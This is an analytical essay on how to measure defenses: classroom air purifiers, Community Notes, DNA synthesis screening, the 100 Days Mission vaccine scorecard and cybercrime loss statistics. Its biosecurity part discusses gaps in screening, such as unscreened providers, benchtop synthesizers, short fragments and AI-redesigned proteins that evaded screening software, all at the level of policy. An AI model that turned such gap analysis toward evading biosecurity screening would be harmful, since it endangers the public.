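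An unmeasured defense should therefore appear in a comparison as unknown, with any upper or lower bounds the evidence supports. Entering zero implies that nobody is protected, and the first proper survey will then appear to show a sudden gain. Leaving the row out is no better, since readers will assume the list is complete. The entries below use the invented numbers above.

| Defense | Coverage | Basis | What would measure it |
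|---|---|---|---|
| Purifiers in classrooms | Unknown; sales suggest 25% at most, apart from homemade units and central filtration | 100,000 sold for 400,000 rooms | Unannounced visits to randomly chosen rooms |
| Germicidal lamps in buildings | Unknown; between 6% and 76% | 60 of 300 replies, from 1,000 buildings | Visits to a random sample of buildings that didn't reply |
| Provenance labels on images | Unknown | Companies' stated support | A random sample of images that people view |

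Inspectors also need a measurement that suits the defense. Carbon dioxide sensors are cheap and can show whether a room gets enough fresh air, but filters and germicidal lamps don't remove carbon dioxide, so a room with excellent filtration could look badly protected. Inspectors could test filters by counting airborne particles while the purifier runs, and lamps by measuring their output.

### Use is not effect: Community Notes

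Even perfect coverage data don't show how much harm a defense prevents. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is a good example because X publishes the notes and users' ratings of them. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* presents Community Notes as a model of information defense without a central authority.

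The public data make it easy to count notes or contributors, but both counts measure activity. A note protects almost nobody if it never appears under its post or appears after most people have seen the post. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 misleading posts get equal numbers of views. Volunteers write notes on 300 of them, X shows 30 of the notes, and each appears after 70% of the post's views. Volunteers have covered 30% of the posts, but readers see a note in only 0.9% of views ($0.03 \times 0.30$). If a visible note halves the rate at which people share a post, the notes cut sharing of misleading posts by about 0.45%.

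Weighting can change that result considerably, even when the number of notes stays the same. If the 30 posts were the most popular and drew 40% of all views, readers would see a note in 12% of views, and sharing would fall by about 6%.

The public data don't directly give the halving in this example. Comparing how often people share a post before and after its note appears would exaggerate the note's effect, because interest in most posts fades within a day or two anyway. It is fairer to compare the post with others of similar age and popularity whose notes narrowly missed the rating needed for X to show them. If sharing falls by 60% after a note appears and by 40% over the same hours on the comparison posts, the note cut sharing by about a third ($1-0.4/0.6$).

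The evidence that passkeys work is weaker. All eight services in the 2026 Index that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after they introduced passkeys. But the Index has only 15 participants, and services that expect a benefit may be more likely to measure it. Only three reported fewer account takeovers, the harm that passkeys are meant to prevent.

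## Measuring how much DNA synthesis is screened

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Screening those orders is one of the few defenses against engineered pathogens that analysts could measure continuously, without waiting for an attack. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that screening is also the best way to stop an attacker, because nearly every method of engineering a dangerous virus requires synthetic DNA. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since the material for a poliovirus genome cost \$300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than \$1,000 today. The paper presents screening as a way to gain time while AI makes laboratory work easier for novices and countermeasures remain slow to reach people.

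### Four rates

A provider first compares the ordered sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, who works for a provider. Providers should also report suspicious orders and keep records, according to a summary of the 2024 US rules by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

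An order can slip through at any of these steps, so "the share of DNA that is screened" could mean several things. The example values in the table are invented.

| Rate | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the order reaches a provider that screens | All dangerous orders | 80% |
| Detection: the provider's software flags it | Dangerous orders that reach such a provider | 95% |
| Follow-up: staff investigate the flag properly | Dangerous orders that the software flags | 90% |
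| Refusal: the provider declines to make the DNA | All dangerous orders | 68% |

If a proper investigation always ends in refusal, the last rate is the product of the other three:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.684$$

The lowest rate has the most room for improvement. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would increase refusals to 71%, while raising coverage from 80% to 90% would increase them to 77%.

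Software that flags harmless genes can also weaken follow-up. If 10 of a million orders are dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff have about 10,000 false alarms to work through and may start to clear flags without much thought. The cost of checking customers therefore affects the follow-up rate. IFP cites a study in which a check cost \$14.04 with a human reviewer and \$1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

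### A buyer who can choose

The 68% applies to buyers who pick a provider at random and try once. The refusal rate is zero for a buyer who knows of a provider that doesn't screen and will ship to them, even if coverage is 99%.

IFP rejects the conclusion that one careless provider makes the rest useless. Its authors worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a model in which an attacker may give up beforehand, may identify an unscreened provider, may be reported after a refusal, and may otherwise try again. A simplified version shows how this works. Let $s$ be the chance that a provider picked at random refuses the order, and $d$ the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is

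$$P = \frac{1-s}{(1-s) + s\,d}$$

The table keeps detection and follow-up as above and sets $d$ at 50%.

| Coverage | Gets the DNA, one random try | Gets the DNA, repeated random tries | Gets the DNA, knows an unscreened provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| 50% | 57% | 73% | 100% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 100% |
| 100% | 15% | 25% | No such provider |

When attackers can try repeatedly, each additional point of coverage helps more than the one before. IFP's model has the same general pattern, with almost no benefit at low coverage and a benefit that grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. But those figures depend on how often attackers give up or get caught, which nobody can estimate from experience because there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. They also depend on how many attackers can find an unscreened provider. If half of them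 can, 74% get the DNA at 80% coverage instead of 48%.

IFP proposes keeping attackers unsure which providers screen orders. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden tracker that sharply cut car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is only partly convincing. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, but someone who wants dangerous DNA may need only a few orders. Uncertainty is more useful when most providers screen, because then even a single order is risky.

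A public list of providers that screen would make coverage easy to check, but it would also help attackers decide which ones to avoid. Publishing the overall screening rate without company names would be a reasonable compromise, provided that an independent body holds the names and can check the figure.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

The best-known coverage figure is that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members agree to screen, hold about 80% of the market. Bionity's copy of the group's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (November 24, 2009), says that the five founding companies represented approximately 80% of global gene synthesis capacity, "according to the companies". Neither the announcement nor later repetitions of the claim explain the calculation.

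The 80% figure then stayed the same while the industry changed. Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* repeated it when reporting a founding member's appearance before a US commission. A later SynBioBeta description says the group "has grown to represent" approximately 80%, although the consortium's starting figure was the same. GEN put the number of gene synthesis companies worldwide at 40 to 50 in an early article about the consortium, and IFP now counts roughly 200. The consortium has also grown, to 40 members from 10 countries, according to Diggans (2025) in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*.

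Five companies out of 40 to 50 is 10 to 13%, and 40 out of 200 is 20%. Both could be consistent with 80% of capacity if the members are much larger than other companies. But capacity is how much DNA a company could make, not how many orders it receives. An attacker can also choose a small company, so the number of companies that don't screen is more relevant than their size. Membership is an imperfect measure of that number because some companies screen without joining.

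There appears to be no newer public estimate of the consortium's share of capacity. Anyone citing the 2009 figure should therefore give its date and say that it measures capacity, and shouldn't use it as a baseline for 2023. The figure is also easy to confuse with IFP's 2030 target, which is for more than 80% of *companies* that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers. A reader who confuses capacity with companies could conclude that the industry had already met the target in 2009.

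Mandatory screening in the largest markets would not quite reach the 80% target either. IFP places 25% of gene-length providers in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU, a total of 69%. If all of them screened, about a third of the providers elsewhere would also have to screen to reach the target.

### What audits have found

Researchers have already tested providers with controlled orders. A 2025 study described by IFP suggested that many providers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though experts disagreed about its methods. IFP's authors also reviewed two unpublished studies from 2023 and 2024 and helped with another, and they say these support the general finding. Some providers that claimed to screen orders did not screen them well enough.

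The organizers kept these studies private to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders can't check the results or use them to track changes over time. IFP's authors also fund work on screening and want it to be mandatory. Their account is still fair evidence that providers' statements overstate protection, but it doesn't support any particular number. Auditors could publish the share of test orders that providers refused without naming companies or sequences.

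Small audits would leave a wide margin of error. If 27 of 30 randomly chosen providers pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is roughly 74% to 97%. The result also depends on the pass mark. A provider that catches 95% of dangerous sequences would catch all of them in a ten-sequence test only 60% of the time. IFP's second target, that 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, therefore needs to specify a pass mark. It also needs to specify whether the 90% refers to all providers or only to those that screen. If it refers only to those that screen, meeting both targets exactly would mean that 72% of all providers screen and do it well.

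### AI-designed proteins

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI design tools can reduce that resemblance. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. This stage of the work took place entirely on computers.

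According to Microsoft, where the project began, the screening tools missed thousands of variants before their developers updated them. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

These two results don't give a before-and-after comparison. "Thousands" out of 75,000 could be a miss rate of 3% or of more than 10%, and that count covers all the variants, while the 97% covers only those judged most dangerous. A proper comparison would give the detection rate for the same sequences on the same tools before and after the update. The 97% also can't be used as a general detection rate, since ordinary dangerous sequences are presumably easier to recognize.

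The practical risk from the missed variants is uncertain because they were computer predictions. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. But the study tested software rather than providers. A provider that hasn't installed the update still has the old detection rate, and one that doesn't screen detects nothing. IFP therefore considers coverage the more urgent problem.

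That ranking may not hold for long. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many screening procedures may be inadequate without further updates because of what AI agents can now do. A detection rate measured against 2023 design tools will therefore go out of date, as a hacking benchmark does. Testers need a fixed set of sequences to track the trend and a new set each year to measure current protection.

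They also need to agree on what counts as dangerous. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype on which four developers compared their tools, using sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. The paper cites ambiguous definitions of risk as one reason accuracy is hard to assess. Two providers can both report 95% detection against different lists. Definitions also change. According to Rutgers, the US definition was due to widen on October 13, 2026 to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a regulated organism. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. A detection rate could fall after such a change simply because the software has more to look for.

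### The rules in late 2026

The United States has gone furthest toward making these rates measurable. Its 2024 framework required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy from providers that screened orders, but it relied on the providers' own statements that they did so. The White House replaced it on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funded scientists will have to buy from certified providers, which must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screening software and providers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

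NIST's tests could provide the first official data series on detection, and perhaps on follow-up, but they will provide little information about coverage. The policy exempts privately funded buyers, and an attacker can buy DNA without federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen private customers in the same way, but NTI points out that they aren't required to. The share of suppliers that do so would be the most useful coverage figure from the policy, and NIST could ask suppliers for this information during certification.

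Counts of reported orders will be harder to interpret. They could rise because more people order dangerous sequences, because software improves or because the definition widens. Controlled test orders help separate these explanations because the testers know how many they sent. However, there may be less testing than planned. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), Wang (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money in time.

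Two bills in Congress could close the gap in coverage. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the Senate version, S. 3741, would apply to all providers that sell to US customers and set up audits and adversarial testing.

Europe had proposals but no mandate in force when IFP surveyed them in June 2026. The table shows what each measure could add.

| Measure | Status | Who would have to screen | What it could make measurable |
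|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Detection in NIST's tests; number of certified suppliers; reports of flagged orders |
| US bill S. 3741 | Pending in November 2026 | All providers selling to US customers | Coverage of the US market; detection and follow-up, through audits |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed as of June 2026 | Providers that the final text covers | Coverage, if regulators register providers; the other rates only with testing |
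| UK mandatory screening | A government priority as of June 2026 | Not settled | The same as for the EU |

IFP cites analyses that put the benefit of mandatory screening in the UK at £3.50 for every £1 spent. This estimate came before any measurement of how well screening performs. It relies on assumptions about how likely an attack is and how many attackers screening would stop, so it is not evidence that screening works.

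National rules can affect screening abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the US market may lead foreign providers to screen without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. One case doesn't establish a trend, but researchers could survey foreign providers about when they began to screen and why.

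### Benchtop synthesizers and short fragments

All these figures apply only to DNA ordered from a company. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) warned that these machines were making production more decentralized. Few are in use so far, according to IFP, but they are on course to make longer sequences and become more widespread. One manufacturer, DNA Script, has announced distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan.

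Measured screening coverage can look stable while actual coverage falls if the measure leaves out benchtop machines. Suppose customers place a million orders a year and 80% go to providers that screen. Benchtop machines then begin to run another 250,000 jobs a year, of which 10% are screened. Coverage of orders is still 80%, but coverage of all synthesis has dropped to 66%.

The new US policy requires machines bought with federal life sciences funding to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the policy covers only new machines. Manufacturers are encouraged to replace or buy back old ones but don't have to. If, hypothetically, 5,000 unscreened machines stay in use and buyers add 1,000 screened ones a year, only 29% of machines will screen after two years, while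 an indicator based on new sales would show 100%.

Manufacturers of DNA synthesizers know how many machines they have sold, and connected machines could report how many jobs they ran and how many they rejected. Nobody seems to publish these figures. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing these machines.

Short fragments of DNA create a similar gap. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and screening software has less sequence to work with in a short fragment. Monrad and colleagues now consider gene-length screening insufficient by itself, because methods for assembling short pieces have improved. Coverage should therefore be reported separately for gene-length orders, short fragments and benchtop jobs. Only gene-length orders have even a rough count of providers, and the share of those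 providers that screen is unknown.

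## Measuring readiness to make vaccines, drugs and tests in 100 days

If screening fails and a dangerous pathogen spreads, the damage depends partly on how soon people can get vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The best-known target is the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have all three ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, welcomed the mission at their June 2021 summit, and the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021) followed that December.

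The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), an independent body, now reports on progress each year. It is funded by the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, according to *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026). IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) sets a separate goal for each type of product. Tests should be accurate, quick, usable at the point of care and approved for immediate use. A first drug regimen should have emergency authorization and be ready to deploy. A vaccine should have emergency authorization and be ready for production at scale. The vaccine goal can therefore be met before many people have been vaccinated.

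IPPS concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas. Much of its evidence comes from a scorecard it produces with Impact Global Health, a research organization.

### What goes into the scorecard

The first edition, published in January 2024, focused on funding and products in development because, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Annual Report* (2024), those areas had the most data. Scorecard 3.0, published in January 2026, covers 13 pathogens from 11 viral families that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers to have high pandemic potential.

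| Indicator | What it records for each pathogen |
|---|---|
| Approved products | Whether a regulator or WHO has approved a vaccine, drug or test |
| Research funding | Money actually disbursed over four years, by funder |
| Candidates | Vaccines and drugs in phase 1, 2 or 3 trials, and tests in late development |
| Platform technologies | How many reusable methods, such as mRNA, developers are using |
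| Regulatory aids | Whether certain tools for faster approval exist or have been used |

Phase 1 trials mainly check safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials study dose and immune response in more people, and phase 3 trials test whether the product works. The scorecard tracks three regulatory aids. The first is a WHO profile describing what a new product should be able to do. The second is the "animal rule", which lets regulators approve a product on animal data when human efficacy trials aren't feasible. The third is an accepted correlate of protection, an immune measurement that predicts whether a person is protected. The scorecard separately tracks funding for platforms that could be used against an unknown disease.

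The scorecard uses one or two viruses to represent each family, and they aren't always the ones WHO is most worried about. For the phenuiviruses, it tracks Rift Valley fever, although WHO's 2024 list has a different virus. For the Ebola family, the WHO list includes the Zaire, Sudan and Marburg viruses but not Bundibugyo, a rare relative that caused an international emergency four months after Scorecard 3.0 came out.

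### Funding

In fiscal 2024, funding for COVID-19 research fell by 18% to \$1.5 billion, and funding for other priority pathogens fell by 29%. Platform funding rose by 21%, or \$150 million. The year before, IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 2.0* had reported a 31% fall for pathogens other than COVID-19. Together, the two falls left funding for these pathogens at 49% of its 2022 level ($0.69 \times 0.71$). Totals from the first edition, IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard Report*, can't extend this series because they combine spending from 2014 to 2022 by type of product.

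The 29% fall depends heavily on chikungunya, where funding dropped by \$60 million, or 81%, from about \$74 million to \$14 million. IPPS calls this drop partly artificial, because the group of organizations answering the funding survey had changed. The scorecard's four-year figures for the ten older pathogens other than COVID-19 add up to about \$1.5 billion. If funding was about the same in 2021 and 2022, the yearly percentages imply a total of roughly \$330 million in 2023. A 29% fall is then about \$96 million, of which chikungunya accounts for \$60 million. By this estimate, funding for the other nine pathogens fell from about \$257 million to \$221 million, or 14%.

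That estimate is rough, but it suggests that funding for the typical pathogen fell much less in 2024 than the headline implies. The two-year fall is probably more reliable, because chikungunya funding spiked in 2023, which would have made the first year's fall look smaller and the second year's larger.

The funding data were also more than a year old when IPPS published them. In January 2026 they still showed platform funding rising, but in August 2025 the US agency BARDA had ended 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of \$500 million. IPPS thinks that figure is probably the most the contracts could have paid out, so it can't be subtracted directly from a year's funding. US cuts matter a great deal because the US government was the largest funder of all three types of platform.

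Even accurate, recent funding data would measure readiness indirectly. Funding is a yearly flow, while readiness is closer to a stock of knowledge, trained people and working factories. Readiness can keep improving for a while after funding falls, and can later decline even if funding recovers, because staff have left and stored doses have expired.

### Candidates in trials

IPPS gives two very different counts of vaccine progress. In one passage, it reports that only three candidates advanced, two into phase 2 and one into phase 3. In another, it reports that ten entered phase 1, eight moved to phase 2 and one moved to phase 3, or 19 in all. The smaller count excludes the phase 1 entries and apparently also COVID-19 vaccines, which account for five of the eight moves to phase 2. That leaves four candidates, one more than IPPS counts. The extra one may be an H5N1 bird flu vaccine, since IPPS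 excludes newly added pathogens from some of its comparisons.

Any comparison of Scorecard 3.0 with Scorecard 2.0 also has to exclude COVID-19. Scorecard 2.0 recorded no new COVID-19 candidates because IPPS did not update the COVID-19 pipeline between the first edition and Scorecard 3.0.

| Candidates that advanced | Scorecard 2.0 | Scorecard 3.0 | Scorecard 3.0 without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
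| Vaccines into phase 1 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Vaccines into phase 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drugs into phase 1 or 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

On a like-for-like basis, the number of vaccines entering phase 1 fell from seven to six. Without that adjustment, it appears to have risen from seven to ten. A difference of one is too small to mean anything, especially since the latest count covers 13 months. More drugs advanced than the year before, which is a little better than IPPS's description of a "contracting pipeline" suggests.

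IPPS reports that the total number of candidates shrank, even excluding COVID-19 and the new pathogens. But it also applied a stricter rule, removing candidates with no sign of activity since 2022. A drug abandoned in 2021 could therefore have stayed in the first two scorecards and disappeared from the third, making an old loss look recent. The third scorecard dropped all three drug candidates for MERS, a coronavirus disease, as inactive. IPPS could fix this problem by applying the new rule to its earlier lists and publishing the revised totals.

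Adding pathogens has the opposite effect. H5N1 added 18 approved vaccines and ten vaccine candidates to the scorecard, but none of them reflects progress made during the year. Hantaan virus added no approved products or candidates in human trials.

The late-stage drug pipeline is almost empty. Only chikungunya, Ebola and mpox have any drug in phase 3, and the only vaccine or drug to move from phase 2 to phase 3 was a children's mpox vaccine. Devex's *The 100 Days Mission has a loooong way to go* reports that the Mission's advocates have set a target of at least two drug candidates ready for mid-stage trials for each WHO priority pathogen. MERS, H5N1 and Hantaan have no drug candidates in human trials. These gaps matter more for deliberate attacks than for natural outbreaks, because an attacker could choose a virus for which no countermeasure exists.

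A candidate leaving the pipeline isn't always a loss. The scorecard lists the antiviral remdesivir as a dropout because a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) found that more Ebola patients died on it than on either of two antibody treatments. That result is useful, and it didn't end the drug's role, since doctors were testing remdesivir against Bundibugyo a few months later.

### Whether the scorecard measures speed

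Each indicator gives a reason to expect a faster response, but none is measured in days. Recent outbreaks can be used to check whether the response is actually faster.

Uganda had outbreaks of Sudan virus in 2022 and 2025. Both times, the same candidate vaccine was available and no vaccine against the virus had been approved. Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak* reports that the first outbreak ended before researchers could start a trial. In 2025 they launched one four days after officials confirmed the outbreak, according to Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda*. The main difference was that by 2025 researchers already had a trial plan, trained teams and doses at hand, none of which the scorecard records.

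A fast launch also doesn't guarantee an early result, because a short outbreak may produce too few cases to show whether a vaccine works. The first group offered the vaccine in 2025 was about 40 people who had been in contact with the first known patient or with that patient's contacts.

The Bundibugyo outbreak was a much harder test. WHO declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026, and IPPS started a 100-day clock. The dates in the table come from IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) and UA.News' *DR Congo begins Bundibugyo virus vaccine trials*. The intervals come from *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* by Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development for epidemics.

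| Milestone | Days after the first report to WHO | Days after the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 12 | 0 |
| First person receives a new Bundibugyo vaccine (Oxford) in a phase 1 trial | 80 | 68 |
| First person receives a second one (Moderna) in a phase 1 trial | 91 | 79 |
| The Mission's deadline | 112 | 100 |
| First person receives a vaccine in an efficacy trial | 171 | 159 |

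By Day 100, the response had missed the goals for vaccines and drugs. Two vaccines were in phase 1 and none was approved. Two drugs were in a randomized trial that had enrolled 200 people within 14 weeks, the fastest ever for Ebola treatments, but neither was authorized for Bundibugyo. Tests came closest to their goal. WHO had listed three for emergency use, while evaluators were still assessing six that could be used near the point of care.

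The efficacy trial began on Day 159 with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against Zaire virus, and researchers plan to add the two new vaccines. Results will probably take several months, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. By October 21, the DRC had confirmed 9,552 cases and 4,602 deaths.

Ebola looked comparatively well covered on the scorecard because it was one of the few diseases with an approved vaccine and drug, but those products were for Zaire virus. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that candidates specific to Bundibugyo had only limited preclinical data when the outbreak began. Earlier work on related viruses still helped, because laboratories could adapt existing tests and vaccine designs. An approved product for one virus is therefore some evidence of readiness for its relatives, but much weaker evidence than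 the scorecard's "Ebola" entry might suggest.

The platform indicator did better. The leading candidates all used existing platforms, and the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make the active ingredient for the Oxford vaccine's first trials, down from 16 days for a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 2025. Both counts begin when the manufacturer receives the essential materials, so they exclude any wait for them.

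### Why a faster step may not shorten the response

CEPI reports that other steps were slower. Laboratories had the samples from survivors that they needed, but transport problems and missing cross-border agreements delayed their use. Capacity for animal testing was also limited at first. When several steps run in parallel and a trial can't begin until all of them are finished, its starting day is set by the slowest:

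$$T_{\text{start}} = \max(T_{\text{doses}},\ T_{\text{laboratory work}},\ T_{\text{permits}})$$

Suppose a trial can start once three parallel steps are finished, with hypothetical times of 60 days for doses, 50 for laboratory work and 40 for permits. Cutting the time for doses to 14 days brings the trial forward by only 10 days, to day 50, when the laboratory work finishes. Records of manufacturing time alone would show a 77% improvement, but the trial would start 17% sooner. Measuring readiness therefore requires timing every step, including the administrative ones.

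The scorecard's new review of Africa comes closer to this by mapping laboratories, trials, regulators and factories. Using a 2023 database, it found only two laboratories on the continent with the highest level of biological containment. In Kenya, local institutions led five of 107 trials. These figures describe capacity that outbreak teams could use, but not how quickly the teams could start using it.

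### When to start the clock

CEPI's comparison with the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 shows how much the starting date matters. In 2026, the first phase 1 dose came 80 days after the first report to WHO. In West Africa that interval was more than twice as long, though no more than 180 days on CEPI's chart. Measured from that first report, the response has become much faster.

The 100-day clock, which starts when WHO declares an emergency, gives the opposite result. The first phase 1 dose came roughly 22 to 42 days after the declaration in West Africa, compared with 68 days in 2026. The West African response looks faster only because WHO took 138 days to declare that emergency. Lurie and Kelland also note that early development of a Zaire vaccine had already begun when the West African epidemic started, whereas Bundibugyo vaccines were at an earlier stage when their outbreak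 began.

Starting the clock at the first report would remove the incentive to declare late, but it would still miss slow detection. CEPI estimates that the first case went unreported for about three months in West Africa, one month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo. Analysts should publish the dates of the first case, first report and declaration, so that readers can separate faster detection from faster development. The outbreaks also differ in virus, place and number of cases, so even with a consistent starting point, analysts can't attribute the whole improvement to preparation.

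Simulation exercises could provide more comparable times if organizers gave the same teams a similar invented virus each year and recorded how long they took to design a vaccine, agree on a trial plan and obtain permits. CEPI calls for such exercises in its Day 100 brief but gives no times from any. IPPS considers systems for rapid activation "under-tested". An exercise can reveal a missing shipping agreement before an outbreak, but it can't show whether a vaccine works or whether frightened people will accept it.

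### Who will keep the record

IPPS will close at the end of February 2027. It said in its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) that it would use the 2026 United Nations meeting on pandemics to seek continuity for the scorecard. According to CEPI, the declaration submitted to the meeting recognized the 100-day target. WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026) reported on September 25 that leaders had renewed their commitment to preparedness. Recognizing the target is useful but doesn't make anyone responsible for measuring progress toward it.

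Governments had also not finished the agreement on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them, which IPPS had expected in May. WHO's director-general told the same meeting that negotiations were continuing. Delays with samples slowed the Bundibugyo response, so the date this agreement takes effect would be a useful indicator.

The future of the outbreak clock is clearer than that of the annual scorecard. On Day 100, IPPS said it would gradually hand over its tracking of countermeasures to a successor and would give details at a meeting in Seoul. It had not named the successor, and the plan does not cover the scorecard.

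Some of the underlying data should survive in any case, because Impact Global Health runs the funding survey. Pandemic PACT, a research funding database, has its own dashboard for the Mission. But according to Pandemic PACT's *Launch Of New Policy Roadmap Data Dashboard Series*, the database also supplies data to the survey, so agreement between the dashboard and the survey would only weakly confirm either one. Whoever takes over the scorecard should produce at least one edition using both the old and new methods. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether a change in 2027 comes from the world's readiness or from the change of authors.

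## Using harm and loss statistics to see who is gaining

Patches, passkeys and vaccine stockpiles are worth having only if they reduce harm, which is one reason to measure harm directly. Losses reflect the net result when both offense and defense improve, so nobody has to decide how many passkeys offset a better exploit. Healey and Jain quote the security veteran Rick Howard, who would define winning as a lower probability that any organization suffers a material cyber event in a given year.

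The difficulty is that harm also changes for reasons unrelated to either side's technology. The losses recorded in a year are roughly

$$L = N \times a \times s \times \ell \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of people or organizations exposed, $a$ is the number of attempts on each, $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $\ell$ is the average loss from a success, and $r$ is the share of losses that victims report. AI and the defenses against it act mainly on $a$, $s$ and $\ell$. But more online shopping raises $N$, inflation raises $\ell$, and a publicity campaign raises $r$. Police can lower $a$ by arresting a gang, without making anyone's computer harder to break into. If $N$ and $r$ each rise by 10%, recorded losses rise by 21% even though no attack has become easier.

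### What each series counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of \$20.9 billion, up from \$16.6 billion in 2024 and \$12.5 billion in 2023. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counts ransom payments in the reports that financial institutions must file. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traces cryptocurrency to wallets that the company has linked to ransomware gangs. Healey and Jain summarize data from Cyentia, which tracks security incidents at companies.

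| Series | Unit | Population | Latest change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet crime losses | Dollars reported in complaints | People and organizations that complain to IC3, mostly in the US | Up 26% in 2025 | FBI |
| Ransom payments in bank reports | Dollars paid | Payments that US financial institutions report | Down 33% in 2024 | FinCEN |
| Ransom payments on blockchains | Dollars received | Criminal wallets identified so far, worldwide | Down 8% in 2025 | Chainalysis |
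| Claimed ransomware victims | Posts on criminals' leak sites | Organizations that gangs name, worldwide | Up 50% in 2025 | Chainalysis |
| Incident likelihood (Cyentia) | Chance of at least one incident | A typical company | Up 3.7-fold since 2008 | Healey and Jain |
| Catastrophe payouts | Dollars paid by insurers | Policyholders | Falling as of 2025 | Healey and Jain |

Different data series can give very different totals. For 2024, the FBI recorded \$12.5 million in ransomware losses, while FinCEN recorded \$734 million in ransom payments, nearly 60 times as much. The FBI explains that some victims report no amount, that its figure normally excludes lost business and repairs, and that it misses victims who go straight to a field office. The median payment for 2024 was \$155,257 in FinCEN's data, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but \$12,738 in Chainalysis's. FinCEN relies on reports from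 banks, which probably miss many small payments.

The choice of starting year can also reverse a trend. FinCEN recorded about \$1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023, 77% more than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of roughly \$620 million. Payments in 2024 were a third lower than in 2023 but 18% higher than in 2022. They were also well below those of 2021, when FinCEN received reports of nearly \$1 billion, according to Money Laundering News' *Has Ransomware Peaked?* (2025).

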